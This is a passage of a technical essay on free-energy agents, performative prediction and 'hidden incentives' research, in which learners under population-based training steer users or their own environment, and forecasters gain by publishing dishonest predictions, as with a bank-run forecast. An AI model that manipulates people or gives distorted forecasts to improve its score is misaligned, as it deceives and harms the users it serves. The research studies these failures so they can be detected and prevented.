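Risk is the divergence between what the agent predicts it will observe and what it prefers to observe. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the hidden state. This version shows that expected free energy doesn't always favor predictable outcomes. If the preferred distribution is an even split between heads and tails, an agent that always gets heads has one bit of risk, while one that gets each half the time has none. The ambiguity term does favor states that produce clear, repeatable observations, but an agent can reduce ambiguity by turning on a light, which makes the world easier to see without making it less varied.

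### Where the information term comes from

Seth and colleagues write that the information terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics, "instead of being bolted on ad hoc". Three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had just published a more skeptical analysis, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). They asked what variational free energy becomes when an agent applies it to the future. They required the new quantity to be a divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its model. They also required it to be an upper bound on expected surprise because, under the free-energy principle, organisms must minimize surprise.

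What Millidge and colleagues call the free energy of the future meets both. It has no reward for information. In the form they emphasize, information gain is added to the quantity the agent minimizes, so the agent tries to explore as little as possible. The size of this penalty depends on how the preferences enter the model. If they apply only to observations, as in the formula for *G* above, and inference is exact, the free energy of the future equals expected surprise, which neither rewards nor penalizes information gain. In the cupboard example, an agent that minimizes expected surprise stays in the dark.

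Expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is "present by construction". With accurate inference, expected free energy is a lower bound on expected surprise, so reducing it does not necessarily reduce surprise. In the cupboard example, the agent that goes out has an average surprise of 1.82 bits, when it could have had 1.32.

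They propose starting instead from an agent that minimizes the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it wants. This objective produces the same information term without anyone having to add it by hand. It also rewards states in which observations are less certain, which cancels the ambiguity term and leaves only risk. The curiosity can then be derived, but from a different principle than minimizing surprise.

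Friston has derived expected free energy in other ways. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) presents it as an upper bound on surprise. This bound and the one from Millidge and colleagues seem to conflict, but both could hold because the first concerns surprise about the organism's own future internal states and actions, and the second concerns surprise about its observations. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) again splits expected free energy into expected value and expected information gain. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), the most likely paths of "conservative particles", a special class of systems, look as if they maximize information gain while minimizing cost. The information term can therefore follow from the physics under extra assumptions about the system, but not from low surprise alone. An engineer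 who wants a curious agent still has to choose an objective that includes it.

### Does the principle apply to real systems?

Friston's broadest claim applies to any system, with or without a brain, that persists and has a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates its inside from its outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, such as those of a cell membrane, and active states, through which the system affects its surroundings. Given the blanket's state, the internal states provide no further information about the external ones. Friston argues that the internal states of such a system will look as if they are inferring what is outside.

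In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found gaps in the proof. Some of Friston's papers define the Markov blanket by which states directly influence which others, while others define it by statistical independence once the system has settled down. Biehl and colleagues constructed examples showing that a system can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. They also gave a counterexample to the original free energy lemma, the step that rewrites the system's motion as a descent on free energy. Even when the lemma holds, the internal states don't necessarily encode the correct Bayesian belief.

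Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these points are correct but that none refutes the principle. They wrote that the principle applies only when the blanket arises from sparse coupling, in which external states have no direct influence on internal or active ones. They acknowledged that early papers had not made this condition explicit and that this made much of the critique understandable.

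Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, then studied how often the conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which have linear equations, random noise and weak coupling. They found that in these systems the conditions hold only for a very narrow range of parameters, and require perception and action to mirror each other in a way that is highly unusual for living things. They also object to treating the average motion of many systems in the same blanket state as if it were the motion of one system's average state, because the average motion leaves out the individual system's history. They compare this to saying that a population maximizes fitness on average, which reveals very little about what one animal will do next.

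Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the calculations and attribute the disputed step to misleading notation in earlier papers. They add that the principle doesn't settle whether systems really minimize free energy or can merely be described that way. This makes the principle easier to defend, but a description that fits a system regardless of how it affects its surroundings can't be used to predict that those surroundings will become more predictable. Agents engineered to minimize free energy are a separate case, and Biehl and colleagues say their critique doesn't apply to them.

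### When the surroundings change too

Bruineberg and colleagues come closest to a theory of drift. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms alter their own environments, as earthworms alter soil. Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a desire path. People late for work cut across a corner of a park and wear a track, which attracts more walkers.

The fit between an agent and its environment can improve through changes in either one. If only the agent can change, it learns, and if only the environment can change, the agent steers it by acting until it conforms to the agent's expectations. In most cases both change, and they settle into a pattern that neither would have reached alone. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore look for the lowest free energy of the whole system instead of asking how well the agent has adapted to a given environment.

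In the simulation, an agent looks for an efficient route to a target. In some runs, the ground changes as the agent crosses it. Both the agent's expectations and the ground's properties depend on parameters that work like counts of past events, and both change more slowly when the starting counts are large. Suppose a patch of ground starts with one count for "open" and one for "blocked". After ten crossings, the chance that it is open has risen from 50% to 92%. If it starts with 100 of each, ten crossings raise the chance only to 52%. The relative size of the agent's and the environment's counts determines which adapts more.

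Bruineberg and colleagues describe this as the environment "learning" about the agent. Fisher and Hohwy similarly note that the world comes to carry information about an agent's beliefs and preferences. Someone who studied the worn grass could work out where people wanted to go.

The simulated agent doesn't know that its steps alter the ground, so it can't be planning to make a path. The path is a by-product of walking, though it makes the route easier to predict. The modelers also decided that crossings would leave traces and that the traces would help. In a park where trampling turned the grass to mud, walkers might spread out to avoid it, making their routes harder to predict. Free energy measures how well the agent and its surroundings fit, so evidence of drift would require a separate measurement of the surroundings' entropy, like the one Rhinehart and colleagues made of the objects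 in their simulated rooms.

### Utility as description length

A related argument starts from goals instead of survival. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) shows that any agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the average number of bits needed to describe the world in a particular code. In Wentworth's example, a builder has a pile of lumber, and the code gives short descriptions to worlds with a house and long ones to worlds without one, so building the house shortens the description.

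The proof takes two lines. For a utility function *u* over a finite number of world states *x*, choose a model *g* with

log₂ *g*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) − log₂ *Z*

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best code for *g* uses −log₂ *g*(*x*) bits for state *x*, which is log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*). More utility therefore means fewer bits. (With infinitely many states the probabilities may not add up to a finite number, and Wentworth then compares descriptions by their difference in length.)

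If the agent's actions give the states a distribution *q*, the average description length is the cross-entropy between *q* and *g*, and it splits into two parts:

−Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ *g*(*x*) = *H*(*q*) + KL[*q* ‖ *g*]

Wentworth's post says the agent makes the world more predictable and makes it look like the model. But the agent minimizes only the sum of the world's unpredictability and its mismatch with the model, so one can rise while the other falls, as the table shows for a world with four possible outcomes. A goal-directed agent therefore doesn't necessarily cause drift.

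| Preferred distribution *g* | What the agent brings about | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B 45% each, C and D 5% each | Always C | 0 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| A and B 45% each, C and D 5% each | A or B, equally often | 1 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| A and B 45% each, C and D 5% each | Always A | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 25% each | Always C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% each | All four, equally often | 2 | 0 | 2 |

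An agent whose world starts out stuck at C improves its score by making the outcome less predictable. It then has no reason to prefer a steady A to a random mixture of A and B. If the preferred distribution is uniform, every behavior has the same score, because divergence rises by as much as entropy falls.

A commenter on the post, localdeity, gave a larger example. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the world, and someone hates a random quarter of its possible states and likes the rest equally. If they get everything they want, it still takes 99.58 bits to describe the world. The commenter accepts that human goals are usually more demanding than this. An agent with a single favorite state and enough control would make that state certain, and the world would then be predictable because of what the agent wants.

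The entropy part can even be made the same for every choice. Suppose an agent chooses whether a coin toss or a die roll will decide some outcome. The coin has 1 bit of entropy and the die 2.58, so the choice seems to affect how predictable the world is. Wentworth redescribes this so that both the toss and the roll always happen and the agent only chooses which one counts. The total is now 3.58 bits either way, and the agent's preferences and choices don't change. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, gave the general construction, in which *g* is uniform over the added variables. The divergence then accounts for all of the agent's reasons for acting.

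In a review of the post, Leon Lang connected it to the dark room. An agent could begin with the "wrong" prediction that the world is already as it wants, then correct the error by changing the world. Lang was not sure whether this explains human behavior, but it is close to the optimistic predictions of Van de Cruys and colleagues. In both cases, the target distribution stays fixed while the agent acts, and it determines whether the world becomes more predictable.

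SMiRL is different because its target changes as it learns. The divergence shrinks as the model learns, whatever the agent does, which leaves the entropy, and the agent can reduce that only by acting. Living things may fall somewhere between a fixed target and a learned one. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that some bodily expectations are innate, while habits gain precision through repetition. The more an organism's expectations come from its own recent past, the closer it is to SMiRL, and the more easily it could get used to a dark room.

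## Predictions that change what they predict

In performative prediction, a published forecast changes the outcomes it forecasts. SMiRL agents act on their surroundings and are rewarded for low surprise, whereas a forecaster may only publish forecasts and aim only for accuracy. Whether publishing forecasts makes the world more predictable depends on how people respond to them and how the forecaster learns.

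A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-negating if it makes that outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will probably be readmitted to hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

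A self-fulfilling forecast moves the probability of an outcome toward the forecast value, which can make the outcome less predictable. A self-fulfilling forecast of 50%, for example, brings the outcome closer to a coin toss. A self-negating forecast can make outcomes more predictable. If a forecast that patients have a 50% chance of returning to hospital prompts follow-up care that cuts the chance to 5%, guessing that each patient will stay home is right 95% of the time.

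### When a published forecast can come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people react to a published forecast in ways that change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered this argument for prices, and Herbert Simon answered it for elections. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents their result in a simple form, where *ŷ* is the forecast and *R*(*ŷ*) is the outcome that follows its publication, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*).

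If *R* is continuous, at least one such forecast exists. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the curve of outcomes must somewhere meet the line on which forecast and outcome are equal. Suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote when the published forecast is 50%, and loses 0.2 points for every point the forecast rises above 50%, because confident supporters stay home. A forecast of 60% then leads to a vote of 58%, but a forecast of 58.3% comes true.

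The theorem guarantees only that some forecast matches its outcome, however uncertain individual cases are. For example, a published patient recovery rate of 50% can come true just as well as one of 99%. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers proved such forecasts exist but did not show how to find them efficiently.

### Learning and steering in one formula

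In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning. Ordinary theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. They replaced it with a distribution map, *D*(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The risk of a model is its average loss on a given distribution:

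Risk(θ, *D*) = E[ℓ(θ; *z*)], with *z* drawn from *D*

Here *z* is one data point, such as a person's characteristics and what happened to them, and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error. Performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ))

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the resulting data give the developer no reason to change the model, even if a different model would produce data that are much easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is far easier to check than optimality. A developer can test for stability with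 data from one deployment, but confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on today's data, and learning means reducing it. The term in brackets is the change in that loss when the data shift from *D*(φ) to *D*(θ), and steering means making that change negative.

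An invented example shows how the two can conflict. A forecaster publishes the probability *p* that a resident will vote, and residents then vote at the rate

*r* = 0.5 + *k*(*p* − 0.5)

except that the rate can't go below 0 or above 1. The number *k* gives the strength and direction of the response. It is positive if residents copy what they expect others to do, and negative if they stay home when they expect others to vote. Let *k* be 0.8 and the current forecast 60%, so that 58% of residents vote. The table compares two new forecasts by squared error.

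| New forecast | Learning term | Steering term | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.244 | +0.003 | 0.246 |
| 100% | 0.420 | −0.320 | 0.100 |

On today's data, 58% is the best possible forecast of turnout and 100% is a terrible one. But publishing a forecast of 100% raises turnout to 90%, which more than makes up for the exaggeration.

The steering term measures a change in loss, not a change in entropy. It can be negative because outcomes have moved closer to the forecast, because they have become less variable, or for both reasons, as in this example.

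### What repeated retraining guarantees

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. Each new model is the one that does best on the data that followed the last deployment:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, *D*(θₜ))

Each round minimizes only the learning term. The main theorem of the 2020 paper says when this process settles down, using three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond. If two models' parameters are a distance *d* apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε*d* apart. (The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.)
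- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the parameters change.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, θₛ, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After *t* rounds,

‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

The proof bounds the effect of a change over one round. Moving the deployed model by *d* moves the data by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε*d*. Because the loss curves upward, its minimum then moves by at most βε*d*/γ. If βε/γ is below 1, every round shrinks the remaining distance.

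This guarantees a stable model, but not a predictable world. In the voting example with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of *k*, so the theorem applies when *k* is between −1 and 1. If each new forecast is the last observed voting rate, a first forecast of 0.6 leads to these results:

| *k* | Successive voting rates | Where the rate ends up | Final variance in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
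| 1.5 | 0.65, 0.725, 0.84, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.525, 0.513, 0.506 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.45, 0.525, 0.488, 0.506 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1.5 | 0.35, 0.725, 0.163, 1, 0, 1 | alternates between 0 and 1 | 0 |

The same learner, with no preference for certainty, makes voting certain when *k* is 1.5 and as uncertain as possible when *k* is 0.5. With *k* at 1.5, the first forecast determines whether everyone or nobody votes, and a first forecast of 0.4 would have led to nobody voting. With *k* at 0.5, the forecasts return to 0.5 because the town's response is centered there. If the response had been centered on 0.9, turnout would have returned to 90%.

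In the last row, the voting rate is perfectly regular, but the forecaster is wrong about every resident. Publishing a forecast of 1 makes everyone stay home, and publishing a forecast of 0 makes everyone vote. The environment has become more predictable while the learner's error has risen to its maximum, so a fall in entropy does not by itself show that a learner has benefited.

### A calibrated forecaster in a coin-toss world

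Perdomo constructed a case in which a forecaster passes demanding tests of accuracy and still does as badly as possible. The outcome is again yes or no, and its probability differs from the forecast by only 0.01. If the forecast *p* is 0.5 or less, the outcome occurs at a rate of *p* + 0.01. If the forecast is higher, the rate is *p* − 0.01.

No single forecast comes true here, because the response is discontinuous at 0.5. But a forecaster can choose at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it. Outcomes then occur at a rate of 0.51 after the first forecast and about 0.49 after the second, so on average they match the forecasts. The forecaster is nearly perfectly calibrated in the strong sense that its error is at most tiny on any test that varies continuously with the forecast. Its squared error is close to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 0.5 on a fair coin toss.

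If the forecaster always predicted 0, the outcome would occur 1% of the time and the squared error would be 0.01. Always predicting 1 would work equally well. Either choice would reduce the entropy of the outcome from about 1 bit to 0.08 bits.

Simple retraining moves away from these better forecasts. A forecaster that starts at 0 observes a rate of 0.01, publishes that, observes 0.02, and reaches 0.5 after 50 rounds. It then alternates between 0.5 and 0.51. Each step toward 0.5 improves the fit to the latest data but makes the next outcome harder to predict. Someone who saw only the forecasts and outcomes could easily conclude that the world was unpredictable and that the forecaster was doing an excellent job without influencing it.

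Perdomo's example proves only that such a case is possible, and people who do almost exactly what a forecast says are probably rare. It builds on a warning by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, that stable models can be far from optimal. Perdomo also proves, more generally, that sufficiently well-calibrated forecasters of yes-or-no outcomes are stable. Calibration methods therefore lead to stability but not, in general, to the lowest performative risk.

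### Retraining when people respond strongly

The theorem on retraining applies only when responses are weak and gradual. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem unlikely to have an efficient solution method.

Real responses to predictions can also change abruptly. Many schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets that help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the likelihood of graduating jumps at such a cutoff.

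A mixture of models gets around both problems. The result applies to any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data it receives. If the developer picks at random among all the models the learner has produced so far, this mixture becomes stable, however people respond. In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise, so no single model is stable. A forecaster that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while one that retrains on its whole history settles near one half.

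Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods tend to prevent runaway feedback. This is true in their sense of stability, which means that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. But the forecaster that mixes 0.5 with a slightly higher number is nearly stable in this sense, and it has the largest error that any fixed forecast could have in its world. Outcomes can also be certain under a stable mixture, since everyone voting is a stable result when *k* is 1.5.

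Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what strong feedback converges to when outcomes also depend on something the model doesn't influence. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. The average watch time is

α*f*\* + β*h*

where *f*\* is the video's quality, *h* is the platform's prediction, and α and β are the strengths of their effects. (This β is not the smoothness in the retraining theorem.) Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable prediction by β. If quality accounts for 10% of the result and prominence for 90%, only a tenth of this distance disappears per round, but after 22 rounds about 90% of it has gone. The predictions end up reflecting quality, even though prominence has nine times as much influence in any one round.

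If β is 1 or more, plain retraining does not converge. Hardt shows that retraining converges if the developer adds a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions. With a penalty weight δ, the multiplier becomes β/(1 + δ), so a β of 1.5 and a δ of 1 give 0.75. The final predictions have the wrong scale but still rank the videos by quality. A similar penalty on distance from 0.5 would prevent the voting forecasts from moving to certainty when *k* is 1.5 and bring them back to 0.5.

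The ranking is less reliable when viewers of some videos respond more to prominence than others do. Hardt gives the formula for this case and notes that the stable predictions may no longer correspond to the signal. Suppose quality adds one minute of watch time to each of two videos, but β is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 and 10 minutes, although the videos are equally good.

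Hardt also assumes that the model doesn't influence the signal. Russell claims that social media recommenders change what people like. If so, part of the signal would respond to the model. Because Hardt's analysis concerns average outcomes, it doesn't show whether individual viewers become easier or harder to predict around those averages.

Given these results, there is no general reason to expect retraining for accuracy to cause drift toward predictability. Depending on how outcomes respond to predictions, retraining can make outcomes certain, make them as uncertain as possible, or return them to where they would have been anyway.

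### Rewarding the forecaster for what happens next

Minimizing performative risk directly is different, because the steering term then counts. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, show why with squared error. If a forecaster publishes *p* and the outcome then occurs at rate *r*, the average squared error is

(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

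The first part is the forecaster's mistake about the rate, and the second is the variance of the outcome. If forecasts don't affect outcomes, the forecaster can reduce only the first part. If they do, the forecaster can also reduce the variance by pushing *r* toward 0 or 1, and may accept a larger mistake about the rate in exchange.

In the voting example, this sum equals 0.25 + (1 − 2*k*)(*p* − 0.5)² as long as the voting rate stays between 0 and 1. The best forecast is 0.5 when *k* is below 0.5, and either 0 or 1 when *k* is above 0.5. For values of *k* between 0.5 and 1, the two ways of learning have opposite effects. With *k* at 0.8, retraining brings turnout to 50% and the squared error to 0.25, while direct minimization brings turnout to 90% or 10% and the error to 0.10.

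Tsoy and colleagues apply their version of the model to a company that estimates how well its drug works. Because of the placebo effect, a more optimistic estimate makes the drug work better. Suppose the drug would cure 60% of patients if the estimate had no effect. In their model, the cure rate after publication is a weighted average of 60% and the published estimate.

If the estimate has a weight of 0.3, an honest forecast of 60% comes true and has a squared error of 0.240. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 67.5%, which raises the cure rate to about 62% and reduces the error to 0.238. If the weight is 0.5, the forecast with the lowest risk is that the drug will cure everyone. The drug then cures 80% of patients, and the error falls to 0.20. More patients recover, but the published estimate is useless for comparing this drug with others.

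Even a forecaster rewarded for steering outcomes can't always make them more predictable. Tsoy and colleagues also consider drivers who avoid whichever road the forecast says will be busy. Suppose road A would be the quieter of two roads on 60% of days without a forecast, and that drivers respond with the same strength of 0.3, but in the opposite direction. Publishing a forecast of 60% reduces the share of days when road A is quieter to 54%. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is about 54.4%, which leaves road A quieter on 55.7% of days. This makes the quieter road slightly easier to predict than publishing 60% does, but still harder to predict than it would be without a public forecast.

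Which way a system steers outcomes also depends on its loss function. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2023) contrast squared error with a loss of 1 − *y*, where *y* is 1 if a student graduates and 0 if not. Squared error rewards accurate forecasts whether students graduate or drop out. The second loss rewards graduation regardless of the forecast, so any effect on predictability is a by-product. As with click rates, outcomes become less predictable as the graduation rate rises to 50% and more predictable as it rises further.

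Changing a population can also make that population harder to learn about. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that developers train on one group and then use on a larger population, where both groups respond to the predictions. In the worst case, the training group behaves as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks better than it is.

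They illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. A job center gives training places to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the training helps them find work. As the center assigns more people to training, the bound on the gap between the model's error in the sample and its error in the population grows. A larger bound is a weaker guarantee, not proof of a larger error, but a developer who changes more of the population can be less sure what to infer about it from the data.

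How much this matters in practice depends on performative power, the extent to which a platform can change what its users do, and on when the forecaster is scored. In Tsoy and colleagues' model, a forecaster scored only once, before people respond, reports the current rate. When a second round also counts, the forecaster shifts its first forecast to make the later outcome less uncertain, even though this makes the first forecast less accurate.

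## When training teaches a system to exploit its own influence

In Tsoy and colleagues' model, a forecaster steers because its designers also score it on what happens after people respond. Designers can create the same incentive without meaning to. Krueger and colleagues showed that a learner trained only on immediate results can begin to steer when its developers change the training method but not the measure of performance.

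### Incentives that a learner may or may not pursue

When an incentive is revealed, training would find the behavior given enough capacity and experience. A learner still may not "pursue" the incentive, which is Krueger and colleagues' term for actually behaving that way. The model may be too small, have too little data or be unlucky, or something else may raise the score more. For example, a recommender could become more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict, but working out which recommendations would do that may be too difficult.

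This makes a negative result hard to interpret. If a recommender hasn't driven anyone away, its training method may be unable to find that strategy, or may find it with another month of training. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", worlds so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive its training revealed. In each, a learner can score well either as intended or by changing the world, and it fails the test if it changes the world.

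### Predicting two numbers

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. B always has a variance of 1. A normally has a variance of σ², but if the learner's previous prediction for B was above 0.5, A's variance drops to zero for one step.

Predicting *b* for B gives an expected squared error of 1 + *b*². Moving the prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 therefore raises the expected error on B by 0.25 but removes an expected error of σ² at the next step, so steering lowers the total whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zero averages a total error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for B averages 1.25, because its less accurate predictions of B make A perfectly predictable.

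Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. Each update moves the prediction for B toward the value of B that the learner just saw, and those values average zero. The reduction in error comes one step later, on A, and the update to B's prediction does not depend on it, so the incentive is present but hidden.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the world. After a set interval of steps, the program overwrites the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts an inner learning process. The outer loop ranked learners only by their loss on the last step of the interval.

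With large populations, the learners often failed. Random data make each learner's prediction for B fluctuate, so a few predictions will be above 0.5 by chance. A learner whose prediction was above 0.5 just before the comparison can predict A easily, so the program is more likely to copy it. The inner loop still doesn't reward steering, but the outer loop selects learners that happen to steer.

### Playing against one's past self

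The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. A myopic learner should defect. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as the failure because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future circumstances. In this test, cooperation plays the same role as making users easier to predict.

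Agents trained by a simple trial-and-error method, with no weight on future rewards, learned to defect. When population-based training tuned the same agents, many cooperated. This failure was more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with short intervals between selections, which give population-based training more chances to select one.

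### Two ways that myopia breaks down

One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon than the inner one. To test it, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the total reward over the last *T* steps. Agents cooperated only when *T* was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts.

But population-based training led to cooperation even when the interval was a single step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is now receiving the benefit. Suppose five cooperators each earn 0, and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 once, and the program copies it over another learner, which also earns 0.5 once. After that, both earn −0.5 per step, less than the remaining cooperators, so the program replaces them.

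This correlation between past and present actions can also mislead a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Their agent gave no weight to future rewards and chose at random 10% of the time. Suppose it cooperates on 95% of steps in one period and defects on 95% of steps in another of equal length. In both periods, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. But most of its cooperative actions follow cooperation and most of its defections follow defection, so across both periods cooperating averages −0.095 and defecting −0.405. An agent that sees only these averages will estimate a higher reward for cooperating.

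In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Myopic training failed in 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, and failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The failures occurred only when the agent was given one invented memory of being punished for repeated defection and began as if it had just cooperated. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect. The result shows that myopic training can fail without meta-learning, but not that it often does.

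A recommender that estimates only immediate clicks could make a similar error, because most of its data on a topic may come from people who have already seen a lot of content about that topic.

### Moving learners between worlds

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run one copy of the environment for each learner and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit.

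If two learners, a cooperator and a defector, each stay in their own world, the cooperator earns 0 per step and the defector earns −0.5, so selection favors the cooperator. If they swap worlds after every step, the cooperator always arrives where the defector has just been and earns −1, while the defector earns 0.5. Steering still changes the world, but it no longer improves the standing of the learner that does it.

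Context swapping reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and no Q-learning agent trained with it cooperated most of the time. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The toy recommender

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article to see whether results on the unit tests predict behavior in a more realistic system. A small neural network predicts which article each visitor will click and puts an article in the top position. Users of the visitor's type then become more interested in that article's topic. Their loyalty to the site also changes depending on how much the top article interests them, and more loyal types visit more often.

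The user base therefore changes regardless of the training method. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. To test whether population-based training would cause more change than ordinary training, the researchers ran 20 trials of each, with 20 learners per trial and the same random seeds.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the user base also changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and more. Faster learning alone might explain some of this, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. They suggest that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. If that holds more widely, a test on a weak model could miss steering that would appear as the model improves.

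The comparison is limited evidence of drift because it measured how far users had moved from their starting point, not how predictable they had become, although a site with one remaining type of user does have a less varied audience. The extra change also depended on the simulation's settings, appearing when all types of user started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than individual interests.

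Context swapping did not help here. It slowed learning under ordinary training and made no significant difference to the amount of change under population-based training. The copies of the site started with the same users but diverged, so a recommender that suited one audience could suit the next one poorly. A real platform would have the same problem, since it has no identical groups of users to rotate recommenders among.

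### Forecasters scored on accuracy

The way a forecaster is scored can also give it a reason to steer. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. The logarithmic score and the squared error both have this property, provided the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work has kept it.

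Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

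Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come true exactly. The table gives the expected squared error for these three and for two less honest forecasts that score better.

| Published probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected squared error | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.30 |

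Among the accurate forecasts, 10% and 90% score equally well, and both score better than 60% because they leave less uncertainty. The scoring therefore doesn't favor the forecast that saves the bank. If the forecaster may also exaggerate, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run more likely than any accurate forecast would. With the logarithmic score, the best forecast is about 97%, which has much the same effect.

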